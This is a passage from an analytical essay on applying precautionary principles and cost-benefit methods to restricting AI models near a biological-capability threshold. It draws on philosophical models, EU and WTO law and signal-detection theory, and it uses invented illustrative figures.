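(1 − d) × f + d × r

Suppose a filter removes 90% of the danger, so that f is 0.1. If the rival is as dangerous as the unfiltered model, the filter reduces the total danger unless every dangerous user switches, in which case the total stays the same. If the rival is less dangerous, perhaps because it is less capable, the filter helps even if they all switch. The filter can increase the total danger only if the rival is more dangerous than the unfiltered model. If the rival is twice as dangerous, this happens when more than about 47% of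 the dangerous users switch.

A developer who argues that restrictions will send users elsewhere therefore has to show that the rival is at least as dangerous overall and that many of the dangerous users would switch to it. Evidence that the rival has weaker safeguards is not enough. The formula leaves out longer-term effects. For example, ordinary customers might also leave, and their money would help the less careful developer build its next model.

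### How often precaution backfires

Critics of precaution cite many examples of harmful precautions, but Ahteensuu notes that a good number of these are hypothetical. One popular argument is that precautionary regulators would have delayed polio vaccines and antibiotics because of their side effects, and that millions of people would have died as a result. This hypothetical assumes that the regulators would have ignored the consequences of delay.

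Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) provide firmer evidence in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, which studies Japan after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The researchers used these differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity consumption, and then deaths at different temperatures.

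People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and his co-authors estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 cities they studied. Those cities contain about 28% of Japan's population, so a similar rate across the country would mean roughly 4,600 deaths. For comparison, they cite an earlier estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the accident.

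The study is good evidence that an expensive precaution can kill people who never encounter the original danger, but weaker evidence that the shutdown was a mistake. The Japanese government also urged households to save electricity, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate. More importantly, the shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, so its death toll should be compared with the deaths a future accident would have caused, multiplied by the probability of that accident. The deaths from the last accident don't supply that figure, and most of them resulted from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. However, the estimate may understate the harm of the shutdown, because it covers only the effect of prices and leaves out any deaths from burning more fossil fuel.

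The government could also have reduced the harm without restarting the reactors, for instance by helping poor and elderly people pay for heating. Similarly, if an AI restriction deprives defenders or doctors of a useful model, a regulator may be able to give them access without abandoning the restriction.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) searched the literature for regulations that critics had called false alarms, meaning that governments acted against a danger that turned out to be minor or nonexistent. They found 88 alleged cases and examined the evidence for each in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report.

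Only four, or about 5%, were false alarms by their definition: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures concerning saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. Most of the rest were real risks, questions scientists had not settled, warnings that never led to regulation, or trade-offs between risks. The harm from the four false alarms was mainly economic, but the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths.

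Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions. Their review shows that critics often use the label "false alarm" carelessly. It doesn't show that only 5% of precautionary regulations are false alarms, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms, not a sample of regulations. Some of the unsettled cases may still turn out to be false alarms. Others may be missing from the list, since critics are unlikely to cite a useful product that was never developed because of regulation. Tickner is also a prominent advocate of precaution, so readers may want a second opinion on the borderline classifications.

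Trade-offs matter most to the paralysis objection, but the review sets that category aside. A precaution against a real danger is not a false alarm, but it can still do more harm than good, as may have happened in Japan. A false alarm about a model might do almost no harm if it leads only to an inexpensive filter. Neither study shows how often precautions against AI will backfire. But they undermine both the assumption that the risks of taking a precaution and of not taking it cancel out, and the assumption that the precaution is harmless.

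### Steel and Bartha: ranking harms by priority

A regulator with evidence of serious risks from both release and restriction still needs a way to compare them. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches develop one in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021). With lexical utilities, a decision-maker first compares how much catastrophic harm to expect from each option, and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties.

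Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the model to situations with several possible catastrophes. They are responding to the objection that the precautionary principle gives no guidance on how to divide resources among such dangers, or between catastrophic and lesser risks. Their model avoids paralysis because it treats catastrophes caused by restriction in the same way as those caused by release. The possibility of catastrophe therefore doesn't rule out either option by itself, and the regulator chooses the one with the least expected catastrophic harm.

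Suppose a biology filter reduces the chance of an engineered epidemic from 0.5% to 0.2%, but slows vaccine research enough to raise the chance of an equally deadly natural epidemic from 0.1% to 0.2%. The combined risk falls from about 0.6% to 0.4%, so the filter is the safer choice under these assumptions.

The following figures, also invented, describe a choice like the one Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview.

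| Option | Ordinary benefit | Chance of a catastrophic attack, optimistic estimate | Chance of a catastrophic attack, pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 1% | 5% |
| Access for defenders only | 20 | 0.5% | 2% |
| No access for anyone | 0 | 1% | 3% |

Access for defenders has the lowest chance of a catastrophe under either estimate, so the lexical model selects it. If complete withholding had the lowest chance, the model would select that instead. The ordinary benefits do not affect the choice in either case.

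This last feature is also the approach's main weakness. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) argues that any lexical model faces a trilemma, although such models have practical advantages and satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which requires some trade-offs between very good and very bad outcomes. One difficulty is that if general release carried a 1.01% chance of catastrophe and access for defenders a 1.00% chance, the model would rank access for defenders higher, however many lives general release might save in ordinary ways. Exact ties are rare, so ordinary benefits would almost never affect the decision. A regulator who ignored such small differences could end up with the circular preferences that Stefánsson described in his earlier paper.

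Stewart suggests reversing the order, so that trade-offs come first and precaution second. The decision-maker keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one acceptable set of probabilities, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. If a catastrophe has a value of −10,000, general release in the table has an expected value of 0 under the optimistic estimate and −400 under the pessimistic one, access for defenders has −30 and −180, and complete withholding has −100 and −300. The decision-maker keeps general release, which is best under the optimistic estimate, and access for defenders, which is best under the pessimistic one, but rejects complete withholding, which is best under neither. The decision-maker then chooses access for defenders, because its lowest expected value is −180, compared with −400 for general release.

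The two methods lead to the same choice here, but they would lead to different ones if the regulator had good reason to accept only the optimistic estimate. The regulator would then choose general release under Stewart's method, but would still choose access for defenders under Steel and Bartha's, giving up most of the ordinary benefit to reduce the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point.

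Any ranking also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) generalise the lexical model to include ethical catastrophes. Their example is excluding men who have sex with men from donating blood, where a precaution against infection may amount to discrimination. A regulator who restricts a powerful model to selected organisations should likewise decide whether treating the others unfairly counts as a catastrophe or an ordinary harm.

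If the possible epidemics are equally bad, the regulator can apply Steel and Bartha's ranking to the models in the laboratory trial without knowing the exact chance of each epidemic. It only needs to know whether the precaution lowers the total chance. A narrow filter on requests about growing dangerous viruses probably lowers it, especially if vetted researchers can still get help with vaccines. A ban on the models is much harder to justify this way, because it would also take them away from everyone working to prevent epidemics.

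## The proportionate principle and its limits on demands for evidence

A regulator who prefers a filter to both a ban and an unrestricted release must still decide how much evidence justifies the filter and what evidence would justify removing it. The proportionate principle helps with the first decision by requiring the threat, the evidence and the precaution to be matched to one another, so that a mild precaution needs less evidence than a severe one. It also rules out any precaution that would fail the test used to justify it. Steel and Randall, its main philosophical defenders, offer less help with the second decision. The most useful limits on how long a regulator can keep asking for evidence come from European and international trade law.

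### Steel's steps from a safety target to a precaution

Steel starts from the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst's view of proportionality, in which precautions "ought to correspond to the perceived dimensions of the risks involved". He thinks it can answer the paralysis objection but is too vague as it stands. A regulator who avoids bans may still choose a milder precaution that does serious harm. Steel therefore defines proportionality by two tests, consistency and efficiency.

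The tests apply to specific rules, which Steel calls versions of the precautionary principle. One version bans any activity that could possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another replaces an activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to such harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Steel would have a regulator construct a version. With the two tests added, there are four steps:

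1. Choose a safety target, and treat any failure to meet it as the harm to prevent.
2. Choose the least demanding knowledge condition that yields a consistent rule.
3. Reject any precaution that the same rule would forbid (consistency).
4. Take the least costly of the precautions that remain (efficiency).

Suppose the target is that no decision about an AI model should materially raise the risk of a major epidemic, and that a model with an uplift above 2 would raise it materially. Based on the laboratory trial's figures for a typical task, releasing the models without precautions has a 13% chance of missing the target. Precautions can also miss it, for instance by slowing vaccine research. The figures below for precautions are invented.

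| Precaution | Chance of materially raising epidemic risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter that exempts vetted researchers | 2% | $5 million |
| The same filter and a six-month delay | 2% | $60 million |
| Filter on all biology requests | 8% | $40 million |
| Withholding the model | 20% | $500 million |

Suppose a rule forbids any action with at least a k% chance of missing the target. If k is 1, the rule forbids release and all four precautions, so it is inconsistent. The lowest whole number that makes the rule consistent is 3, at which it still forbids release but allows the first two precautions. Of these, the narrow filter on its own is the efficient choice because it costs less than the filter with a delay.

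No value of k would justify withholding the model, because any rule strict enough to forbid release at 13% also forbids withholding at 20%. Steel applies the same reasoning to war, arguing that the principle cannot justify a pre-emptive invasion, such as that of Iraq in 2003, if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

A k between 9 and 13 would allow the broad filter, so it needs stronger evidence than the narrow filter does. This matters for the dispute over whether the threshold refers to a typical task, where the chance of crossing is 13%, or to the core sequence, where it is 7%. Both figures are high enough to justify the narrow filter, so the regulator can impose it without settling the dispute. Only the 13% figure would justify the broad filter.

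The example also shows why Steel rejects setting one fixed minimum of evidence for every case, a popular reply to the paralysis objection. If the minimum were 5%, the regulator would still face a contradiction whenever the only effective precaution had more than a 5% chance of missing the target.

Other defenders try to avoid the contradiction by judging precautions more leniently than the activities they restrict. Sandin suggests that a precaution relates to one particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics takes a precaution against infection, even if their heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Steel answers that nothing justifies disregarding a plausible and significant harm. He also rejects the appeal to a government's stronger duty not to do harm, because passing a regulation is an action, and a government that harms people by regulating violates that same duty.

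A regulator can make Steel's consistency test too easy to pass by choosing a narrow target. If the target were only to keep novices' uplift below 2, a ban would pass because withholding the model could never miss that target. The target therefore has to cover the harms that precautions can cause. The test also treats all failures alike, so a precaution with a 2% chance of causing a far deadlier epidemic would pass as easily as the narrow filter. Steel and Bartha's later model handles that case better by comparing expected catastrophic harm, but it requires more information.

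A 3% condition is also easy to trigger. If a trial were as imprecise as the one by Hong and colleagues, a model would need a measured uplift below about 1.1 to avoid a filter. Many harmless models would therefore start with one. That may be acceptable while filters are cheap and safe, but it makes the conditions for removing them more important.

### Randall's remedies that produce evidence

Randall's form can be adjusted in the same way. It calls for a remedy stronger than R when there is evidence stronger than E of a threat greater than T. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T combines the size of a possible harm with its likelihood, and E reflects how incomplete our knowledge is. R covers responses ranging from averting the threat to repairing the damage and adapting to what cannot be repaired.

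Randall wants a remedy to protect people and also to produce evidence about the threat or about how well different remedies work. When a remedy is more likely to produce such evidence, a smaller threat and weaker evidence are enough to justify it, even if people doubt that it will work.

This gives a regulator a reason to consider precautions other than the cheapest. Suppose keeping records of blocked requests adds $1 million to the cost of the narrow filter. Steel's efficiency test favours the filter without records because it protects people equally well for less money. But the records would show how often the filter blocks legitimate researchers, and testers could use them to study attempts to get past it. Withholding the model would not produce this evidence. Randall would count the evidence in favour of the more expensive filter.

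A regulator could abuse Randall's reasoning by presenting every new trial as a remedy that produces evidence. The reasoning supports only trials that are likely to be informative, and near the threshold even a trial with thousands of participants may be inconclusive. Randall also does not specify when the search for evidence should end. He accepts that a precautionary principle cannot determine decisions on its own and calls for a procedural framework to apply it.

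### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Union's treaty mentions the precautionary principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the EU's executive intended to use it. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but they contain detailed limits on precaution.

The guidelines separate the decision to act from the choice of precaution. The European Commission considers the decision to act "eminently political", because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Before officials invoke the principle, they must identify a possible harm, and scientists must evaluate it as fully as the data allow. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. A borderline test result can meet these conditions. Even so,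 the right response may be to do nothing, to fund research or to warn the public.

Any precaution must be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A ban is sometimes the only possible response, but the authorities should consider less restrictive measures that protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits.

Precautions should also be comparable in nature and scope to those in similar areas where the data are complete. This requirement is also called consistency, though it differs from Steel's test of the same name. If a regulator requires only a filter for models that have clearly crossed the biological threshold, it could not easily justify banning a model with a borderline result, because it would be treating a suspected danger more harshly than a proven one. A related rule against discrimination requires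 the regulator to treat comparable developers alike.

Officials must also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. This includes an economic analysis where feasible, but the European Commission gives protecting health more weight than economic considerations.

Who bears the burden of proof varies from case to case. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, EU law treats a product as hazardous until its producer has done the scientific work needed to assess it. For other products, officials may place the burden on the producer as part of a particular precaution, but they cannot do so for all products, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. An AI regulator could likewise place the burden on developers only for capabilities related to biological weapons.

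The guidelines also distinguish the caution that scientists build into a risk assessment from the precautions that officials take afterwards. An annex notes that combining several worst-case assumptions makes an underestimate less likely but exaggerates the risk. An AI regulator that combines a lowered threshold with an upper-bound test could exaggerate the risk in the same way.

The European Commission is less strict about duration. It wants officials to review precautions as the science develops, but to keep them while the data are inconclusive and the risk is "too high to be imposed on society". A model that stayed close to the threshold could be restricted permanently.

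### Pfizer v Council: more than a hypothetical risk

Farmers once added the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to promote growth. Denmark banned this use in 1998, fearing that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Doctors would then lose the use of a group of related antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify the ban and that a full risk assessment would require figures on how much resistance spread from livestock.

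The Council, which represents the EU's member governments, still withdrew permission to use virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in animal feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the decision. In September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of the company's claims, according to a case record from UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme.

Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court barred authorities from basing a precaution on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on scientifically unverified conjecture. But they don't need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or how serious it is. Pfizer objected that the studies behind the ban gave no definitive answer. The court replied that the authorities did not have to wait for more research, because waiting until harm appeared would defeat the purpose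 of precaution.

The court did require the authorities to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as possible, normally from independent experts whose work met standards of excellence and transparency. If the authorities rejected the experts' opinion, they had to give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Once they had met these conditions, the court would intervene only for an obvious error. Segnana approves of this restraint, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk society should accept.

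The concern about the models in the laboratory trial would probably count as more than hypothetical, because Zhang and colleagues' computer tests support it.

The ruling protects regulators from demands for more evidence before they act, but gives developers little protection against repeated demands from a regulator. It also does not ensure that a temporary measure is short. The 1998 regulation described the ban as an "interim protective measure" that the authorities could reconsider after further investigations. Almost four years passed before the court decided whether the ban had been lawful.

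### Article 5.7: a duty to look for the missing evidence

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. It normally requires governments to have adequate scientific evidence for a restriction, but Article 5.7 allows provisional measures without it. The European Commission quotes the WTO's appeal judges, who identified four conditions in a case about Japanese rules on agricultural products:

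- the relevant scientific information is insufficient;
- the government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available;
- the government seeks the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment;
- the government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government must meet the first two conditions to adopt a measure and the other two to keep it. If it fails any of them, it violates the article.

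The third condition is unusual because it places a duty on the government that imposes the restriction. An exporter may also carry out studies, but the government cannot simply wait for them. The agreement doesn't cover AI capabilities, but an AI regulator that voluntarily adopted the article's structure could not restrict a model and then do nothing until the developer proved the model safe.

How long a reasonable period lasts depends on the case, including how hard the information is to obtain and what kind of measure is in force. The European Commission interprets it as the time needed to finish the research and evaluate the risk from the results. It adds that officials should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. But it also says that how long a provisional measure stays in force depends on the progress of science, not on a fixed time limit. Officials could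 therefore renew the measure after each review in which the results are inconclusive.

| Approach | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | The trigger and the choice of precaution | When a precaution should end |
| Randall | The trigger and the choice of precaution | How much evidence is enough |
| European Commission | Mainly the choice of precaution | How long uncertainty can keep a precaution in force |
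| Pfizer ruling | The trigger, and how long a company can make the authorities wait | How much more evidence they may demand later |
| Article 5.7 | Duration, and a government's freedom to do nothing | How long a reasonable period is |

### A procedure for a borderline result

A regulator can combine these limits into one procedure. Its last step goes beyond the philosophers and the law, because neither settles what should happen when a review is inconclusive.

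1. **Rules.** Before testing, the regulator publishes the capability threshold, the safety target, the test tasks and the possible precautions.
2. **Trigger.** The regulator acts only if scientific evidence, and not conjecture, meets the least demanding knowledge condition that yields a consistent rule.
3. **Precaution.** It rejects inconsistent precautions and chooses the cheapest of the rest, or a slightly more expensive one that will produce useful evidence.
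4. **Exit.** It states what result would lift the precaution, who will run the trial and who will pay.
5. **Review.** It sets a date that allows time for the trial and for an analysis of the results.
6. **Stopping rule.** If the combined evidence is still inconclusive on that date, the regulator may not order another trial. It keeps the least costly consistent precaution as a standing condition, and drops any others.

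For the models in the laboratory trial, a 3% chance that uplift exceeds 2 triggers the precaution, which is the narrow filter with records of blocked requests. The evidence meets this threshold for both the typical task and the core sequence.

The regulator promises to remove the filter if the chance falls below 3%. If the measured uplift stayed at 1.39, reaching that threshold would take about 430 participants in total, roughly 280 more than Hong and colleagues recruited. The new trial would have to use the same models and tasks so that its results could be combined with theirs. The developer provides the models and the money, and the regulator chooses an independent laboratory to run the trial.

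A review date one year later is realistic, given how long the original trial took. Any delay should count against whoever causes it. The filter stays if the developer withholds the models, but if the regulator is late in approving the trial or analysing the results, the filter lapses until the regulator has finished.

The table shows three possible outcomes, assuming that the uncertainty shrinks as expected with the additional participants.

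| Combined estimate of uplift | 95% interval | Chance that uplift exceeds 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1% | Remove the filter |
| 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 12% | Apply the stopping rule |
| 3.0 | 2.1 to 4.4 | 98% | Treat the models as above the threshold |

In the second case, the regulator has almost three times as much data as before, but the chance of a crossing is still about 13% because the estimate moved closer to the threshold as the interval narrowed. An inconclusive result like this is likely. If the original estimate accurately represents the uncertainty, the combined result has about an even chance of removing the filter, and nearly all the other outcomes are inconclusive. The chance of showing a clear crossing is well below 1%.

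Under the stopping rule, the filter remains in the second case because a 12% chance still meets the trigger and the filter is still cheap. The developer has to accept it but doesn't have to pay for a third trial. The developer may volunteer further evidence, as long as it registers each trial in advance and submits all the results. The regulator may reopen the case only if new evidence appears, such as signs that people are getting past the filter. A substantially more capable model would count as a new case.

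The rule is harder on developers when every effective precaution is burdensome. If the only consistent option were to restrict the models to vetted users, a 12% chance could keep them from the public indefinitely. Because a longer restriction is a greater burden, a regulator could reasonably require stronger evidence for a standing precaution than for a temporary one. It might restrict access for a year at a 12% chance but require a 30% chance to extend the restriction. The regulator would have to publish both figures before the first trial.

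### Whether this is cost-benefit analysis renamed

Critics may say that comparing the risks of release and restriction, then choosing the least burdensome precaution, is cost-benefit analysis under another name. This criticism is most convincing when applied to the European Commission's approach, which requires a precaution to bring an overall advantage. Giving health extra weight changes how an analyst values the outcomes, but the analyst still compares benefits with costs.

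Steel's rule differs more clearly from cost-benefit analysis. In the standard analysis described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysts put a monetary value on each outcome, often by estimating what people would pay for it, then multiply each value by the outcome's probability and add up the results. Steel's regulator compares costs only among precautions that pass the consistency test, and does not ask whether the safety target is worth the money. Suppose the $5 million filter prevents harm with an expected value of $3 million. A cost-benefit analyst would reject the filter, but a regulator following Steel's rule would still recommend it.

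The two methods also require different information. The analyst needs a value for an epidemic and a probability for each step leading to it. Steel's regulator only has to judge whether the evidence for a threat meets the knowledge condition. The example above stated that condition in percentages, but it may be qualitative, such as a requirement that a controlled experiment point to a danger.

Randall presents his principle as an addition to ordinary risk management, which usually relies on cost-benefit analysis. If there is credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate harm, he calls for measures "beyond those recommended by ordinary risk management". He combines the two approaches in a single framework. His principle would be redundant if it always led to the same measures as ordinary risk management.

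A regulator might still weigh costs and benefits when it sets the safety target, but it would do so for the whole policy and wouldn't repeat the calculation for each model. A developer couldn't avoid a filter by producing a low estimate of the harm the filter prevents, and the regulator couldn't tighten the target because it disliked one result.

The drawback of this stability is that the rule can require precautions whose burdens outweigh their benefits. Steel leaves some room to avoid this by distinguishing what the principle recommends from whether people should follow it in a particular case. A regulator could reject a recommended filter as too expensive, but would have to justify the exception openly.

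### Whether "proportionate" is too vague to bind a regulator

Many critics think precautionary principles give officials too much freedom. Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* reports that a committee of the British House of Commons called the principle "ill-defined and practically unsatisfactory" and advised the government not to use the term. Academic critics cited in the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* say the Commission's guidelines set no minimum level of evidence, place no effective constraint on officials and ignore cases where reducing one risk increases another. They also say the Commission assumes that officials can easily reverse a precaution, although a product may keep a bad reputation after its restrictions end.

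Vague rules can also favour rich companies. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) discusses reports that people have invoked precaution to exclude competitors who could not afford expensive safety studies. A leading AI company could probably pay for a trial with 280 participants, but a small one might not be able to. The large company would then have a reason to support demanding tests.

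Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar respond by restating the principle as a scheme for arguments that appeal to precaution. A structured argument lets others see which condition a regulator claims to have met and challenge that claim. This helps guard against arbitrary decisions, but a regulator can still use a well-structured argument to demand a fourth trial.

Another reply is that courts can enforce the limits. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as both a source of power for EU institutions and a limit on their discretion. In the Pfizer case, the court also said it would check whether a measure complied with the institutions' own published guidelines. A regulator that publishes a threshold and a review date is therefore easier to challenge than one that promises only to be reasonable.

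But courts can enforce only what the guidelines contain. If a rule allows precautions until the data are conclusive, a judge looking for obvious errors will rarely find one in a request for more data. So the critics are right that the word "proportionate" does not stop a regulator from repeatedly asking for more data.

The procedure is stricter because a developer can check the regulator's conduct against specific commitments. If the regulator switches to a new laboratory task after a favourable result, it breaks the rules it published before testing. If it orders another trial after an inconclusive review, it breaks the stopping rule. A judge can rule on either complaint without deciding how dangerous the model is or what response would be proportionate.

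The regulator still has considerable power when it writes the rules. It could set the exit condition at a one-in-a-million chance, which no practical trial would satisfy, and then apply that condition faithfully. Publishing the condition would at least expose the problem before a developer spent money on a trial. The European Commission's rule against aiming at zero risk would also give developers grounds to object.

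The procedure reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of large companies. A small developer can keep the narrow filter instead of paying for a trial, but it has no such option under a ban. A regulator that imposes a ban therefore has a stronger reason to pay for the trial itself.

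## The cost-benefit view: weighing false alarms against false clearances

Under the proportionate principle, a regulator may have to impose a filter that costs more than the harm it prevents. Supporters of the cost-benefit view avoid this by doing without a precautionary principle. They argue that a false clearance often does much more harm than a false alarm, and that a regulator who takes this difference into account will be cautious whenever the benefits justify it.

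*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) recommends cost-benefit analysis to US federal agencies. Phillips-Robins complains that under a precautionary principle, officials know they must do something about a threat, but not what to do or how much to spend. Defenders of the principle often add a de minimis level below which risks can be ignored, but he replies that the right level varies. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Setting each level requires numbers, and he thinks officials who have them might as well use them to compare costs and benefits.

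The cost-benefit view need not favour developers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes support precaution, because the costs of early measures, such as extra guardrails after worrying interim tests, are often only additive.

### The probability that justifies a precaution

Suppose a regulator must either impose a precaution or clear a model. Let p be the probability that the model is above the capability threshold. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what the precaution costs if the model is below the threshold. Let L be the loss that the precaution averts if the model is above it, after subtracting the precaution's own cost. The precaution is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

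p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the precaution is justified only if the probability is above 50%. At the 13% estimated from the laboratory trial, L, the harm from a false clearance, must be at least 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7, times as large as C, the harm from a false alarm. At the 7% estimated for the core sequence, L must be about 13 times as large as C.

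The answer depends on the precaution. The following figures are in invented units.

| Precaution | C | L | Probability needed | Decision at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the model | 20 | 100 | 17% | Do not impose |
| Add safeguards | 3 | 80 | 3.6% | Impose |

The block averts more harm than the safeguards if the model is dangerous, but costs far more if it is harmless. A probability of danger above 17% is not enough to justify the block, because the regulator could use the safeguards instead. At 20%, the block has an expected net benefit of 4 units, compared with 13.6 for the safeguards. The block becomes the better choice only above about 46%.

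A regulator who follows this rule may seem overcautious. If every model had a 4% chance of being dangerous, the regulator would impose the safeguards on all of them, and about 24 out of 25 would be false alarms. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) explains similar behaviour with the example of a walker who sees the grass move and suspects a snake. To add numbers, suppose a detour takes one minute and a bite is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. The walker should take the detour whenever the chance of a bite is above one in 1,000, even if the grass is nearly always harmless.

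The scientific convention of limiting false alarms to 5% ignores these costs, which is why Kaivanto and Kwon, in *The precautionary principle as a heuristic patch*, consider it unsuitable for policy. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) describes an alternative by Mudge and co-authors. For a study of a given size, they choose the two error rates that have the smallest weighted sum, with weights based on the cost of each error. A regulator could design a capability trial this way and accept more false alarms when a false clearance would be especially harmful.

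### Kaivanto's signal-detection model

Kaivanto develops the idea with signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cutoff when a test cannot separate two groups perfectly. In his model, the test scores of harmless and harmful products overlap. The regulator restricts any product that scores above the cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more harmful products but causes more false alarms.

The best cutoff is the score at which

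(probability of the score if harmful) / (probability of the score if harmless) = ((1 − q) / q) × (C / L)

where q is the probability that the product is harmful before the test. This is the C / (C + L) rule applied to the probability after the test.

The ranges overlap less when the test is better at telling harmful products from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this ability, called discriminability or d′, by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. The table applies his formula, using the four values of d′ that he plots, to a model with a 13% chance of being above the threshold and to the safeguards described above.

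| d′ | Harmless models cleared | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 19% | 3% |
| 2 | 62% | 5% |

With a d′ of 0.2, the regulator should impose the safeguards without waiting for the test, because practically no score would justify clearance. Kaivanto calls this a red light. A green light means that practically no score would justify restriction, which happens when the expected loss from a false alarm is much larger than that from a false clearance. An amber light, or "wait and monitor", means that the result could reasonably change the decision. In this example, a test with a d′ of 2 gives an amber light.

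When a test discriminates poorly, a moderate difference in expected costs is enough to settle the decision. This matters near a capability threshold, where small differences in uplift are hard to detect. If scores vary as much as estimates from a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, the d′ is about 3.4 for distinguishing an uplift of 1 from an uplift of 3, but only about 0.3 for distinguishing 1.9 from 2.1. The strong principle can require thousands of participants to tell apart AI models this close, whereas a regulator using Kaivanto's model can decide at once from the costs.

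Kaivanto also concludes that a regulator must specify a precaution before deciding whether it is warranted, because each precaution has its own error costs. Any danger a precaution creates counts against it by raising C and lowering L. If several precautions qualify for a red light, the regulator chooses the one with the highest net benefit. Kaivanto presents this as an interpretation of the weak principle, since he reads "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration as requiring benefits to exceed costs.

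He nevertheless thinks that ideal decision-makers would not need the principle. If scientists and officials were all "full-fledged Bayesians", they would express their uncertainty as probabilities and update them with each new result. They could then combine the same probabilities with different costs for different purposes. On his account, precautionary principles are useful because they correct for scientists' tendency to report whether a result is significant at a fixed level instead.

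Kaivanto doubts that his method can work for general-purpose AI models. He contrasts them with products that firms test in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting with limits on time and scale. A company testing a medical AI tool can identify its likely uses and what would happen if the regulator made a mistake. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its users include careful people, careless people and criminals. Kaivanto concludes in the revised version of his paper that this "precludes credible identification of misclassification costs".

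His doubt is most persuasive when the decision is about a whole model. To estimate the cost of blocking one, a regulator would have to value everything people might do with it. A filter on requests about growing dangerous viruses affects far fewer uses, so the cost of its false alarms is easier to estimate. The loss the filter averts is still very uncertain, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and whether they would succeed.

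### Break-even analysis

A regulator who can't estimate the loss can still ask how large it would have to be to justify the known costs of preventing it. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, calls this break-even analysis and says that it works best when officials can identify an upper or lower bound. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of his examples. A project has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in costs, but it will also kill 1,000 sea otters. The project is worthwhile unless an otter is worth more than $5,000, which officials may find easier to judge than an otter's exact value.

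The $5 million filter from the previous section is another example. Assume that it does no harm and helps only if the model is above the threshold. At a 13% probability that the model is above it, the filter breaks even by preventing 5 / 0.13, or about $38 million, of expected harm from a dangerous model. Suppose an epidemic would kill a million people and the regulator values each death prevented at $10 million, or $10 trillion in total. The filter is then worthwhile if it would reduce the chance of such an epidemic from a dangerous model by more than about one in 260,000. Withholding the model at a cost of $500 million would have to reduce that chance by more than one in 2,600.

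Officials still have to judge whether the filter would reduce the risk that much, but they no longer need a precise probability. They also need some way to value the harm. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein's work, reports that he suggests using benchmarks from other regulations, such as the value officials assign to a statistical life.

Break-even analysis can settle a case even when the range of possible benefits is very wide. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis is inadequate if a technology has $900 million in benefits and could cause a wide range of exceptionally serious harms whose probabilities nobody can estimate. The regulator could calculate how likely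 the harms would have to be to justify regulation, but wouldn't know whether they were that likely.

### Limited release before final approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), proposes a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or must have a beta test with a limited number of users. After a beta test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the model.

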